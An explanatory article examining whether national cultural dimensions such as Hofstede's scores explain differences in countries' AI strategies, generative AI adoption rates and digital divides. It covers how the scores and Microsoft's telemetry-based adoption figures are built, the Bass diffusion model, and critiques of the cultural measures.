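# National culture as an explanation of countries' AI strategies, AI adoption and digital divides

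## Background: cultural dimensions, AI adoption and the digital divide

National culture is the values and habits that most people in a country grow up with and share. Since the 1970s, psychologists and management researchers have tried to measure it by surveying people in many countries and scoring each country on a few common scales. They have used the scores to explain many kinds of national differences, and in recent years these have included differences in artificial intelligence. Governments' AI strategies differ in tone and priorities, and populations have taken up generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) at very different rates. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used it, compared with 13.4% in Thailand, according to Microsoft figures that the Thai news agency InfoQuest reported in September 2026.

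A cultural explanation attributes part of such a difference to shared values. Perhaps people who dislike the unfamiliar are slower to try chatbots, or elect governments that regulate them sooner. But there are other strong explanations. The Emirates are far richer than Thailand, and countries also differ in language, laws, institutions and how well their firms are managed. Any of these can be a confounder, a factor related to both culture and AI use that can create a false link between them. It is hard for researchers to tell whether culture explains anything once they have accounted for the confounders.

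### How a country gets a score

A cultural dimension is a scale for comparing whole countries on one shared value. The scores usually come from averaged survey answers. The best known come from surveys that IBM gave its employees around the world about their work between 1967 and 1973. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who worked at IBM, analysed the results. Hofstede recalls in *The concept of culture* that, as a psychologist, he first compared individuals and for a long time made no progress. He found a pattern when he compared countries. Secretaries and engineers gave different answers, but both groups' answers ranked the countries in the same order, according to an online exhibition about Hofstede's life. Using all 117,000 questionnaires, he then grouped the questions whose country averages rose and fell together, and each group became a dimension. His first book on these dimensions,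 *Culture's Consequences* (1980), covered 40 countries, and he later extended the scores to 50 countries and three regions.

The arithmetic behind a score is simple. For uncertainty avoidance, which is how far members of a society feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations and prefer rules and predictability, Hofstede used three questions. Should an employee keep to company rules even when breaking them would serve the company? How often do you feel nervous or tense at work? How long do you expect to stay with the firm? Employees answered the first two on five-point scales, on which 1 meant strong agreement or constant tension. The index is then:

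300 − 30 × (average answer on rules) − 40 × (average answer on tension) − (percentage planning to leave within five years)

A country that averages 3 on both scales, with 30% of staff planning to leave, scores 300 − 90 − 120 − 30 = 60. If its average answer on tension moves half a point towards "always", the score rises to 80. Hofstede picked the constants so that most countries would score between 0 and 100, though a few fall outside that range. AFS-USA's *Hofstede's Dimension Values Around the World*, for example, lists Portugal at 104 for uncertainty avoidance. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other countries' scores. It is also an average, and people within a country vary a good deal. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* recommends reading the world maps of his dimensions as rough "climate maps".

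The IBM data yielded four dimensions: uncertainty avoidance, power distance, individualism and masculinity. Power distance is how far people accept that power is unequally distributed. The individualism scale runs from loyalty to a group (collectivism) at the low end to personal autonomy at the high end. Masculinity, a label that many researchers now avoid, is how much a society values competition and achievement over cooperation and quality of life.

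Two more dimensions came later, from other surveys. Long-term orientation is the weight a society gives to perseverance and future reward over the present and tradition. Researchers first measured it with a questionnaire built around Chinese values, which they gave to respondents in 23 countries. Michael Minkov later recalculated it for many more countries from the World Values Survey, a long-running set of national opinion surveys. He also used that survey to derive the sixth dimension, indulgence. Indulgence is how freely a society lets people follow their desires for enjoyment, and its opposite is restraint.

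Most studies of AI that use these scores take them from the file Hofstede put online in December 2015, on his page *Dimension data matrix*. The file's values for seven countries that often appear in the AI research are as follows.

| Country | Power distance | Individualism | Masculinity | Uncertainty avoidance | Long-term orientation | Indulgence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 91 | 62 | 46 | 26 | 68 |
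| Japan | 54 | 46 | 95 | 92 | 88 | 42 |
| Singapore | 74 | 20 | 48 | 8 | 72 | 46 |
| South Korea | 60 | 18 | 39 | 85 | 100 | 29 |
| France | 68 | 71 | 43 | 86 | 63 | 48 |
| Spain | 57 | 51 | 42 | 86 | 48 | 44 |
| Denmark | 18 | 74 | 16 | 23 | 35 | 70 |

Two studies can both report "Hofstede's individualism" but rely on different data, depending on which edition of the scores they use. The Culture Factor, the consultancy that now markets the model, publishes revised scores in its *Country Comparison tool*. Austria's individualism score rose from 55 in the older table to 77, while Australia's fell from 90 to 73.

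### Other ways of measuring culture

Hofstede's scale is the most widely used, but competing scales disagree with it. The GLOBE project, which the American management scholar Robert House started in the 1990s, surveyed about 17,000 middle managers in 62 societies on nine dimensions. Its main innovation was to ask each question twice, first about how things are in the manager's society (practices) and then about how they ought to be (values). The two sets of answers often differed sharply, with managers in orderly, rule-bound societies tending to want fewer rules and managers in disorderly ones wanting more. The meaning of a reported effect of "uncertainty avoidance" therefore depends on which scale the study used. Singapore and Denmark, for example, are near the bottom of Hofstede's scale and near the top of GLOBE's scale for practices.

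From the late 1980s, the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz had schoolteachers and students in dozens of countries rate how important several dozen values, such as social order or an exciting life, were as guiding principles in their lives. He arranged the national averages along three axes: embeddedness in the group versus autonomy, hierarchy versus egalitarianism, and mastery of the world versus harmony with it.

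Political scientists more often use the map that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, which samples whole populations rather than one company's staff or one profession. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mostly reflects how much importance people give to religion, family and authority. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance, participation and personal choice. Rich countries cluster in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, so income is an especially difficult confounder for studies that use this map.

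In 2011, the American psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues measured another cultural dimension, tightness, which is how strict a society's norms are and how strongly it punishes people for breaking them. They asked 6,823 people in 33 countries how far they agreed with six statements, such as that their country has many social norms that people are supposed to follow. Singapore and South Korea were among the tightest countries, and the United States and Spain were much looser. Singapore has very strict norms but shows almost no fear of the unknown on Hofstede's scale, so a theory that links "rule-following" to AI has to specify whether it means strict norms or fear of the unknown.

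### Strategies, readiness and use

What the scores are supposed to explain needs the same care, because the literature often runs together three quite different outcomes.

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and governing AI. Canada published the first in 2017, and dozens of governments have followed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps the main collection in its AI Policy Observatory. Researchers read the documents, or count their words with software, to see how much space each gives to topics such as ethics or economic growth. This tells them what a government chose to announce, but not whether it spent the money or whether anyone in the country changed their habits.

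AI readiness is an index of a government's or country's capacity to use AI. The usual source is the *Government AI Readiness Index* from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, which ranks nearly all the world's governments on factors such as digital infrastructure, data and the strength of the local technology sector. The International Monetary Fund publishes a similar AI Preparedness Index. Many of the things these indices measure cost money, so rich countries score well almost by construction. The indices don't count users, and a country can have far more capacity than use. The United States leads the world in AI infrastructure and in the most advanced models, yet Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) ranked it only 24th by the share of people using AI. Because capacity and use can differ, Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduced separate indices for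 frontier development, infrastructure and use.

AI adoption is the share of people or firms that use AI. For people, the broadest source is Microsoft's series of AI diffusion reports. For firms, it is official surveys such as those of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Denmark led the EU in Eurostat's 2024 survey, with 27.6% of firms with ten or more workers using AI, well ahead of France and Spain. Microsoft's figures for individuals in the first quarter of 2026 reverse that order, with Denmark at 31.2%, Spain at 44.2% and France at 47.8%. Whether Danish culture appears to favour AI therefore depends on which dataset is used.

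### How Microsoft estimates the share of people using AI

Microsoft's figure is the estimated share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. No one surveyed them. The raw material is telemetry, the diagnostic data that Windows computers send back to the company, and Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how they turn it into a population share by multiplying three quantities:

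AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of the population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

For the first quantity, the researchers look in the anonymised logs for visits to AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded usage in the month, because rarely used computers would lower the AI share. A harder problem is that many people refuse to send diagnostic data, especially in parts of Europe. If the proportion who agree in a country is below the world average, the researchers blend the country's figure with the global one, giving the global figure more weight when fewer people agree. For example, if 40% of the observed users in a country use AI, the global figure is 20%, and people there agree to share data at half the average rate, the estimate is 30%.

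To calculate the second quantity, the researchers divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share to get the number of all desktop machines and tablets, and then divide that by the working-age population. They rescale the result to run from 0.1 in the countries with the fewest devices to 1 in those with the most. The logs barely cover phones, so the researchers assume that each country's ratio of mobile to desktop AI use matches the ratio for its web traffic in general. Finally, they subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both desktop and mobile. If 20% use it on desktop and 15% on mobile, the overlap is 3% and the total is 32%.

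The result covers 147 economies using one definition, which no survey has matched, but its weaknesses matter more than usual for research on culture. Misra and colleagues warn that telemetry is sparse in Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. The blending step moves estimates for countries where many users refuse to share data towards the world average, so if reluctance to share data is itself a cultural trait, the measure partly reflects culture. The device step builds computer ownership, and therefore income, into the estimate. The figure also counts a person who tried a chatbot briefly the same as one who works with it all day.

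### The digital divide and its present size

The digital divide is unequal access to digital technology, unequal skill and use, or unequal benefit from it. Researchers identified these three levels in turn, as each earlier problem shrank in rich countries. In the 1990s they were concerned with access to computers and the internet. In 2002 the sociologist Eszter Hargittai showed that American internet users differed greatly in how well they could find things online, and called this the second-level divide. Later work, notably by Alexander van Deursen and Ellen Helsper in 2015, added a third level because people with similar access and skills still got unequal returns in work, money or services.

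All three levels apply to AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts internet access at 90.1% in the Global North (roughly the rich industrial countries) and 65.7% in the Global South (roughly the developing ones), and basic digital skills at 70.1% and 48.2%. Dividing the share of people who use AI by the share who are online gives about 31% in the North and 23% in the South, so the gap in AI use is 12 points in the whole population but about 7 among people online. There is much less evidence on benefits. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* describes sharp differences in how well countries turn access into productivity, jobs and better public services, but no series tracks these differences across countries the way Microsoft's tracks use.

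MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reported that the newest edition of that series, with data to June 2026, came out on 21 September 2026. Together with the earlier editions, it provides four measurements of the gap.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
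| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide. The gap has widened in percentage points, but the ratio between the two shares has hardly changed. The North's share was 1.75 times the South's in the first half of 2025 and 1.78 times a year later, because both grew by about a quarter. The percentage-point gap is the fairer measure if the concern is how many more people in every hundred are being left out, while the ratio is fairer if the concern is whether the South is falling behind in its pace of growth.

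Averages for the North and South also hide most of the variation that a cultural explanation would have to account for, since some rich countries are much further apart than the two averages. InfoQuest lists AI adoption in the second quarter of 2026 at 64.3% in Singapore, 49.6% in France and 45.1% in Spain. *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives 40.6% for South Korea, 33.0% for the United States and 24.7% for Japan. France and Japan are six points apart on Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance, but the French are twice as likely as the Japanese to use AI.

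## How a shared value could change a country's use of AI

As France and Japan show, a culture score alone predicts little. A shared value changes a country's use of AI only if it leads someone to act differently, such as a worker who tries a chatbot, a manager who buys licences or a minister who drafts a law. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen. These affect different outcomes, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and the steps between the value and the outcome are the least well documented. *Is there an entrepreneurial culture?* (2014), a review of research on culture, innovation and new firms, called the evidence on the processes linking culture to behaviour "sparse and inconsistent".

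### The proposed routes

Most directly, a shared value could affect how willing individuals are to try new tools. Most research on this willingness builds on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. In this model, people who think a tool is useful and easy to use form an intention to use it, which leads them to use it. Culture could change those beliefs or how much weight people give them. Someone who dislikes ambiguity may hesitate over a chatbot that answers the same question differently each time, even if it is useful. Someone in a collectivist society may care less about their own opinion of the chatbot than about whether their colleagues use it. Researchers usually predict that people in countries with high uncertainty avoidance use AI less, even when they have the same income and internet connection as people elsewhere. Because this prediction is about individuals,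 Srite and Karahanna (2006), in *National Cultural Values in Technology Acceptance*, measured each respondent's own values instead of giving everyone their country's score.

At work, managers often decide whether employees get an AI tool. Shane (1995), in *Uncertainty Avoidance and the Preference for Innovation Championing Roles*, asked 4,405 people from 68 countries about four roles that help a new idea survive inside a firm, such as the "organizational maverick", who lets innovators work around company rules. People from countries that accept uncertainty liked these roles more. If managers act on such preferences, uncertainty avoidance should reduce firms' use of AI more than individuals' use. Denmark fits this prediction, since it has much lower uncertainty avoidance than France or Spain and leads them in firms' use of AI but not in individuals' use. Three countries are weak evidence,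 though, and Shane recorded people's stated preferences, which may differ from what their firms did.

Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues (2026), in *The association between national culture and AI readiness*, expect power distance to hold countries back, because centralised decisions and deference to superiors restrict the flow of information. Junior staff, for example, may find a good use for a chatbot and never mention it. But orders also spread quickly in a hierarchy, so if the director wants AI, everyone may be using it within a month. *Long-term oriented culture, performance pressure and corporate innovation*, a study of Chinese firms, cites earlier research which found that power distance helped innovation in some cases and hindered it in others.

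An older experiment shows that predictions about hierarchy can fail. Gert Jan Hofstede (2001), Geert Hofstede's son, describes it in *Adoption of communication technologies and national culture*. Researchers had American and Singaporean business students discuss a topic either face to face or through software that hid who had written what. They expected anonymity to free the Singaporeans from following their leader and to make little difference to the Americans. Instead, the Singaporeans behaved the same way in both conditions and the Americans contributed much less when anonymous. The researchers then attributed both results to culture, saying that the Americans had lost the chance to get credit for their ideas and that anonymity did not suit the way the Singaporean groups worked. This may be true, but the researchers arrived at these explanations after their predictions had failed, so the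 explanations need a new test.

One way governments could pass on a shared value is through rules. Gorodnichenko and Roland (2011), in *Which Dimensions of Culture Matter for Long Run Growth?*, describe uncertainty-avoiding societies as trying to prevent surprises with strict laws and safety measures, which suggests that they would regulate AI earlier and more tightly. But Japan scores 92 on uncertainty avoidance, and Komatsu and colleagues describe its approach to AI as voluntary, non-binding guidance. Where governments do adopt strict rules, these may reduce AI use by delaying products or increase it by reassuring people who would otherwise stay away.

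The other way is central planning, which should be easier where people accept authority and put collective goals first. Komatsu and colleagues give the example of Singapore, whose government directs AI development with grants, computing power, training and regulation. Countries that plan this way should have high readiness at first, and high use later if the programmes work. But Singapore is also rich, small and well administered, so we can't tell how much of its success is due to culture rather than income or institutions.

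The last route is through long-term investment. Societies with a long-term orientation should be readier to pay now for research, data centres and education that bring returns years later, so Komatsu and colleagues expect them to be better prepared for AI. The study of Chinese firms similarly argues that companies' controlling shareholders would aim for long-term value. This route applies much more to readiness than to use, because people can use a free chatbot without investing for the long term. The United States has the most AI infrastructure but scores only 26 on long-term orientation, compared with Japan's 88. American investors may have spent heavily for other reasons, such as deep capital markets.

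### Values that predict in both directions

Uncertainty avoidance is the clearest example of a value that could either increase or reduce AI use. People who feel threatened by the unfamiliar may distrust a new technology, but they may also want machines that make life more predictable. They might welcome a system that spots faults on a production line and distrust a chatbot that can invent court cases. High uncertainty avoidance could therefore go with more use of industrial AI and less use of chatbots, and a study that combines the two could find no effect.

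A shared value's effect may also depend on the stage of a product's life. Giarratana and Torres studied software security firms from 11 countries that sold in the United States between 1993 and 2000. They argue that firms from uncertainty-avoiding countries may be worse at developing new products but better at the commercial stage, where they build longer-lasting brands.

Collectivism also has two opposing effects. The economists Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Gérard Roland give the fullest account of them in *Culture, Institutions, and the Wealth of Nations* (2017). They argue that individualist societies give status to people who stand out, so inventors there earn admiration as well as money. A government can seize the money but not the admiration, so individualism should encourage invention even under bad institutions. Collectivist societies discourage standing out but find it easier to coordinate.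 In the economists' model, better coordination raises output once, while more invention raises the growth rate, so individualist societies produce more in the long run.

That argument is about inventing things, but most countries use AI invented elsewhere. The habit of following the group may help a country adopt it, because once a few respected colleagues use a chatbot, the rest may follow quickly.

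### The Bass model

The American marketing researcher Frank Bass published a model in 1969 that shows how these two tendencies play out over time. Let F be the share of the population that has already adopted a product. The share that adopts in the next period is

new adopters = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The first bracket is the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so now. It has a fixed part, p, for people who adopt independently, and a part that grows with the number of existing users, qF, for people who imitate. Researchers call p the innovation effect and q the imitation effect. The second bracket represents the people who have not yet adopted.

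Suppose that people in country A tend to make up their own minds (p = 0.03, q = 0.3), while people in country B are slow to go first but quick to follow (p = 0.01, q = 0.6). In the first period there is no one to imitate, so 3% adopt in A and 1% in B. In the second, A adds (0.03 + 0.3 × 0.03) × 0.97, or 3.8%, and B adds (0.01 + 0.6 × 0.01) × 0.99, or 1.6%. Continuing in the same way gives:

| Period | A: new adopters | A: total | B: new adopters | B: total |
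|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 11.5% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 17.2% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 23.9% | 5.8% | 14.7% |
| 6 | 7.7% | 31.7% | 8.4% | 23.1% |
| 7 | 8.5% | 40.2% | 11.4% | 34.5% |
| 8 | 9.0% | 49.2% | 14.2% | 48.7% |
| 9 | 9.0% | 58.2% | 15.5% | 64.2% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 66.8% | 14.2% | 78.3% |

Country B gains more new users than A from the sixth period and overtakes it in total users in the ninth. If A is individualist and B collectivist, a researcher who compares them in period 5 will report that individualism speeds adoption, and one who does so in period 10 will report that it slows adoption, even though both measured correctly and neither country's values changed. B's lead peaks at about 14 points in period 11 and then shrinks, because everyone in this model eventually adopts.

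Lee, Trimi and Kim (2013), in *The impact of cultural differences on technology adoption*, fitted the Bass model to mobile phone adoption in the United States and South Korea, which score 91 and 18 on individualism. The innovation effect was stronger in the United States and the imitation effect stronger in South Korea. They concluded that individualists look for information themselves from formal sources, while collectivists rely on the opinions of like-minded people who already have the product. *ICT product diffusion in US and Korean markets*, another Bass study of mobile subscribers in the two countries, only partly confirmed this, finding that culture made a difference to imitators but not to innovators. With only two countries, neither study can rule out other causes of the gap, such as the countries' differences in income, population density and how their phone companies compete.

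The model is even harder to apply to AI. *Negative relationship between cultural individualism and ChatGPT usage* (Żulicki, 2026) attributes that relationship across 21 countries to imitation, but the survey dates from late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. The individualist country in the example would still be ahead at that point unless a period lasted little more than a month, and no one knows how long a period is for generative AI. Early in a product's life, many combinations of p and q also fit the data about equally well, and Microsoft's series has only four measurements so far. Real countries may also level off well below 100%, at ceilings that depend on income, internet access or language.

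### What happened with earlier technologies

Research on innovation mostly supports the individualist side of the argument. In 1993 Scott Shane compared Hofstede's scores with the number of trademarks per head in 33 countries. According to *Hofstede and Shane revisited* (2012), he found more trademarks per head in individualist countries and fewer in countries that scored high on uncertainty avoidance or power distance. But a trademark protects a brand and doesn't require an invention. Shane used trademarks to measure innovation, whereas Giarratana and Torres use them to measure the commercial stage, where they expect uncertainty avoidance to help.

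Gorodnichenko and Roland found that individualist countries had more patents per million people, one of their measures of innovation. They also looked at output per worker. In a summary of their research, they estimate that a rise of one standard deviation in individualism, about the difference between Venezuela and Greece, raises income by 60% to 87%. They couldn't control for income because it was the outcome, but the link between individualism and income remained after they controlled for institutions, education, geography and other factors.

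Countries may become more individualist as they get richer. To account for this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, something related to the supposed cause that should affect the outcome only through that cause. Theirs was how far a population's mix of blood types differs from that of a very individualist country. They argue that parents pass on both genes and values, and that blood types don't make anyone richer.

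The word "only" is the weak point, because populations with similar blood types have often been in contact for centuries and may have exchanged technology as well as values. Two other economists, Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg, use genetic distance to measure barriers to the spread of technology. Gorodnichenko and Roland controlled for the speed of diffusion and still found an effect. They also tested their theory with US census data and found that people from more individualist ethnic backgrounds were more likely to become scientists and researchers. This is better evidence than another cross-country regression, because everyone in the data lives under American institutions.

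Across 74 countries, Gorodnichenko and Roland found that uncertainty avoidance was positively related to output per worker once they held individualism constant. A rise of one standard deviation went with 23% to 41% more output, depending on the other controls. Uncertainty avoidance had no significant effect on its own. The study measured output rather than AI use, but its results do not suggest that fear of the unknown generally holds economies back.

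Studies of technology adoption are closer to the question of who uses AI, and two of them controlled for income. Gert Jan Hofstede examined seven technologies, from newspapers to mobile phones, in 56 countries in 1997. He entered national income into the regressions first, so culture could explain only the variation that income did not. For personal computers, income alone accounted for 84% of the variation between countries, and adding uncertainty avoidance raised this to 87%. Among the 25 richest countries, income accounted for 47%, and adding uncertainty avoidance raised this to 77%. Rich countries that were more uncertainty-avoiding had fewer computers and fewer mobile phones. Culture seems to have mattered more once most people could afford the product. However, some of these links may be due to chance, because there were only 25 countries and the procedure picked out significant results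 from several cultural dimensions and technologies.

He also found signs that the effect was temporary. The link between uncertainty avoidance and mobile phones weakened in each of the next two years, while the average number of phones rose from 100 to 223 per 1,000 people. He cites the marketing researcher Marieke de Mooij, who had found that for consumer goods in Europe this correlation was "lost or inverted" once a product was well established. The Bass model produces the same pattern if uncertainty avoidance lowers p but does not change q. Generative AI, which 18.8% of the world's working-age population now uses, is roughly where mobile phones were in those years. If it follows the same course, a correlation from 2024 may already be out of date.

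Erumban and de Jong (2006), in *Cross-country differences in ICT adoption*, measured adoption by the share of national income spent on information and communication technology in 42 countries and by computers per head in 49. After controlling for income and education, they found that power distance and uncertainty avoidance were the most important cultural dimensions. The two studies agree on uncertainty avoidance but not on power distance, which added only one percentage point to the explained variation in computer ownership in Gert Jan Hofstede's larger sample. Because the finding on power distance depends so much on the choice of countries and controls, it is a weak basis for predictions about AI.

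Results from individuals differ again. A meta-analysis of technology acceptance research pooled 22 studies, published between 1989 and 2019, with 26,186 respondents in 15 countries. It counted how often each cultural dimension had a statistically significant effect. Individualism was significantly related to people's intention to use a technology in five of six tests, and the relationship was negative on average. Power distance was significantly and positively related to intention in all six tests. Researchers usually predict the opposite of both results for countries. Uncertainty avoidance was significantly related to finding technology easier to use, also in all six tests. It also strengthened the link between trusting a technology and intending to use it, which fits the idea that cautious people want reassurance more than to be left alone.

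These counts are less decisive than they look. The average effect of power distance was 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to zero. Journals are also more likely to publish significant results than null ones, so a tally of published tests tends to exaggerate the share that are significant. Most respondents were students or employees, and many studies asked about intentions without checking what people later did. The meta-analysis also did not adjust for national income, so where respondents came from different countries, differences in wealth could be mistaken for differences in values.

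## How well country scores measure culture

If country scores do not measure national values, a correlation between them and AI use is weak evidence that culture explains AI use, however well a researcher measured that use. The British management scholar Brendan McSweeney argued in the journal *Human Relations* in 2002 that Hofstede's scores do not measure national values.

### McSweeney's objections and Hofstede's reply

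Hofstede reasoned that IBM employees in similar jobs differ mainly in nationality, so differences in their answers should reflect national culture. McSweeney disputed this inference. Around 1970, a job at an American computer company was far more unusual in Pakistan than in the United States, so IBM's Pakistani staff may have been much less typical of their country than its American staff were of theirs.

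Some of the samples were also very small. Pakistan contributed 37 employees to the first survey and 70 to the second, and Singapore only 58 in total. McSweeney's most basic objection was to treating a nation as a single culture. Any group has an average, whether or not its members share a culture, and region, class or occupation might explain their answers better than nationality.

Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that he had measured differences between countries, and that any well-matched samples can reveal them. This reasoning works if IBM staff differed from their compatriots by the same amount everywhere. But if IBM's American staff were 10 points more individualist than other Americans, and its Pakistani staff 30 points more individualist than other Pakistanis, the scores would understate the gap between the two countries by 20 points.

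Hofstede defended his scores mainly by arguing that they agreed with other evidence. While teaching at a Swiss business school in the early 1970s, he gave some of the IBM questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries who worked for other organisations. The main country differences reappeared, so working at IBM could not explain them. Translation could not explain them either, because everyone had answered in English. By 1980 he had collected about 90 significant correlations between his scores and other data, such as income inequality and spending on foreign aid, and by 2001 he had more than 400. Other researchers had also repeated the survey with groups such as airline pilots and consumers.

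It is hard to judge the 400 correlations without knowing how many others researchers tried and found insignificant. The repeated surveys are better evidence because they could have failed to confirm the dimensions. Hofstede acknowledged that they usually confirmed most of the dimensions but not all, and that "different replications confirm different dimensions". He also claimed less for the scores than many of their users do. He called the dimensions constructs, which researchers should drop if they stop predicting behaviour, and said that economic, political or institutional factors are often better explanations.

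### Variation within countries

Hofstede himself calculated that nationality accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in IBM employees' answers. McSweeney (2013) cites a review of research on individualism in which country explained 1.2% of the differences between individuals. Someone's nationality is therefore a very poor predictor of their personal values.

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found a larger share. Differences between countries made up 16.6% of the variance in individualism and 20.8% in power distance, which left about 80% within countries. However, their data points were sample averages, which remove most of the differences between individuals. The 80% is therefore variation between groups from the same country, such as students and managers, or people who answered in different decades.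 The share within countries would be even higher among individuals, which is consistent with the two smaller figures.

Some other groupings explained differences in values better than nationality did. Seven broad types of occupation accounted for about half of the variance in power distance, more than twice as much as 32 countries and regions did. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. This complicates research on AI, because countries with more office workers may differ both in their average values and in how much use they have for chatbots.

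But a small share of the variance does not make country averages useless. If ρ is the share of variance between countries and n is the number of respondents from each, the reliability of a country's average is:

reliability = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Reliability is the share of the variation between country averages that is real rather than due to who happened to answer. With Hofstede's 4.2%, a sample of 58 people gives a reliability of 0.72, and 1,000 people give 0.98. Individual differences largely cancel out in a big sample, so Singapore's score is rough but the scores of countries with many respondents are precise. However, the formula assumes that respondents were drawn at random from the population being described. Surveying more IBM employees would measure IBM employees more precisely, but they might still differ from the rest of their country's population.

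### Which dimensions reappear in newer data

The IBM answers are more than fifty years old, but their age may matter less than it seems. *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?* (van Hoorn, Maseland and Beugelsdijk, 2021) used the World Values Survey to rebuild Hofstede's dimensions for two generations. The later generation was more individualist and indulgent on average and accepted less power distance, but countries had mostly kept their positions relative to one another. If so, a study that only compares countries can still use old scores. The method assumes that people's values stay much the same as they age. Otherwise, a difference between generations could be a difference between old and young.

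Other studies also find that values have changed, but they differ on which ones. Gert Jan Hofstede, in *Cultures change. So what?*, cites research on people born in over 100 countries during the 20th century, which found that individualism rose and long-term orientation fell. In the 558 studies that Taras and colleagues pooled, power distance and uncertainty avoidance fell over time while individualism stayed fairly stable. The same researchers had earlier combined 451 studies, with over half a million respondents, to calculate replacement scores for 49 countries and regions, with separate scores for different periods (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2012, *Improving national cultural indices using a longitudinal meta-analysis of Hofstede's dimensions*). Researchers can therefore choose scores from the same period as the outcome they are studying, although even the newest scores are much older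 than ChatGPT.

A more serious problem is that some dimensions may not exist in the form Hofstede described. Michael Minkov, who had worked with him on the later dimensions, tested the model with a survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. Individualism reappeared clearly, but power distance looked like part of the same dimension. The questions meant to measure masculinity did not form a single dimension.

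Minkov's data also did not support Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index, which assumes that countries where people want strict rules are also countries where people feel anxious. Support for strict rules was linked to collectivism but not to anxiety. *A Reconsideration of Hofstede's Fifth Dimension* (2018), which used the same survey, concluded that long-term orientation was important but lacked theoretical coherence. It proposed a similar dimension called flexibility versus monumentalism, based on how highly people regard themselves, how constant they think their personality is and how willing they are to help others.

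Minkov and the Estonian researcher Anneli Kaasa later extended this work to 102 countries. Their revised model has two dimensions, individualism and flexibility, so it omits the value that researchers most often expect to slow the spread of AI. This omission can be consistent with the finding that countries keep their positions, because a researcher can pick questions that resemble Hofstede's and track the resulting score across generations even if those questions do not measure a single underlying value.

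### The revised individualism scores

Minkov's survey also changed the scores that many students and researchers copy from the internet. The consultancy The Culture Factor had run the survey with the advertising agency Mediacom in 2015 and 2016. Its *Frequently asked questions* dates the change to 16 October 2023, when the company replaced its scores for individualism and long-term orientation. It did not update the other dimensions at the same time, so Japan's current profile combines a new individualism score with the old uncertainty avoidance score of 92.

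This table compares the individualism scores in Hofstede's 2015 file with those The Culture Factor now publishes, and ranks the six countries against one another.

| Country | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| Italy | 76 | 53 | 2 | 5 |
| Ireland | 70 | 58 | 3 | 4 |
| Japan | 46 | 62 | 4 | 1 |
| Portugal | 27 | 59 | 5 | 3 |
| Singapore | 20 | 43 | 6 | 6 |

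The United States used to have the highest individualism score in the world and is now slightly below Japan, which textbooks often present as its collectivist opposite. The US lead over Singapore has shrunk from 71 points to 17. Japan's score has also risen above 50, which the consultancy uses as a rough dividing line between collectivist and individualist countries.

The Culture Factor offers two possible reasons for the fall in the United States' individualism score. Rising inequality may have made the country less individualist, or the original score may have been too high because IBM's American respondents were mostly white, a group that still scores higher than Hispanic Americans. The new index also uses different questions, which could change a country's score even if its values and sample stayed the same. Since van Hoorn and colleagues found little change in countries' relative positions,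 better samples and different questions probably explain much of the reshuffling of countries in the new index.

When a study takes its scores from the website, the download date usually shows which version it used. An exception is the first week of March 2025, when a technical error restored an older set of scores.

### Two opposite scales for uncertainty avoidance

Researchers who use uncertainty avoidance can choose between Hofstede's scale and two GLOBE scales of the same name, one for practices and one for values. Countries that score high on Hofstede's scale tend to score low on GLOBE's practices scale. *What did GLOBE really measure?* (Hofstede, 2006) reports a correlation of −0.62 between the two. Hofstede's scores have a weak positive correlation (0.35) with GLOBE's values scale, which records how respondents think things ought to be.

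Sunil Venaik and Paul Brewer of the University of Queensland examined the conflict in 2010 and concluded that the scales measure different things. GLOBE asked managers whether rules covered most situations in their society and whether most people led structured lives with few surprises. Venaik and Brewer calculated that the question about tension at work counts for about 63% more in Hofstede's index than the question about rules. They therefore treat Hofstede's index as measuring stress, GLOBE's practices scores as measuring how far rules govern daily life, and GLOBE's values scores as measuring how far people want them to.

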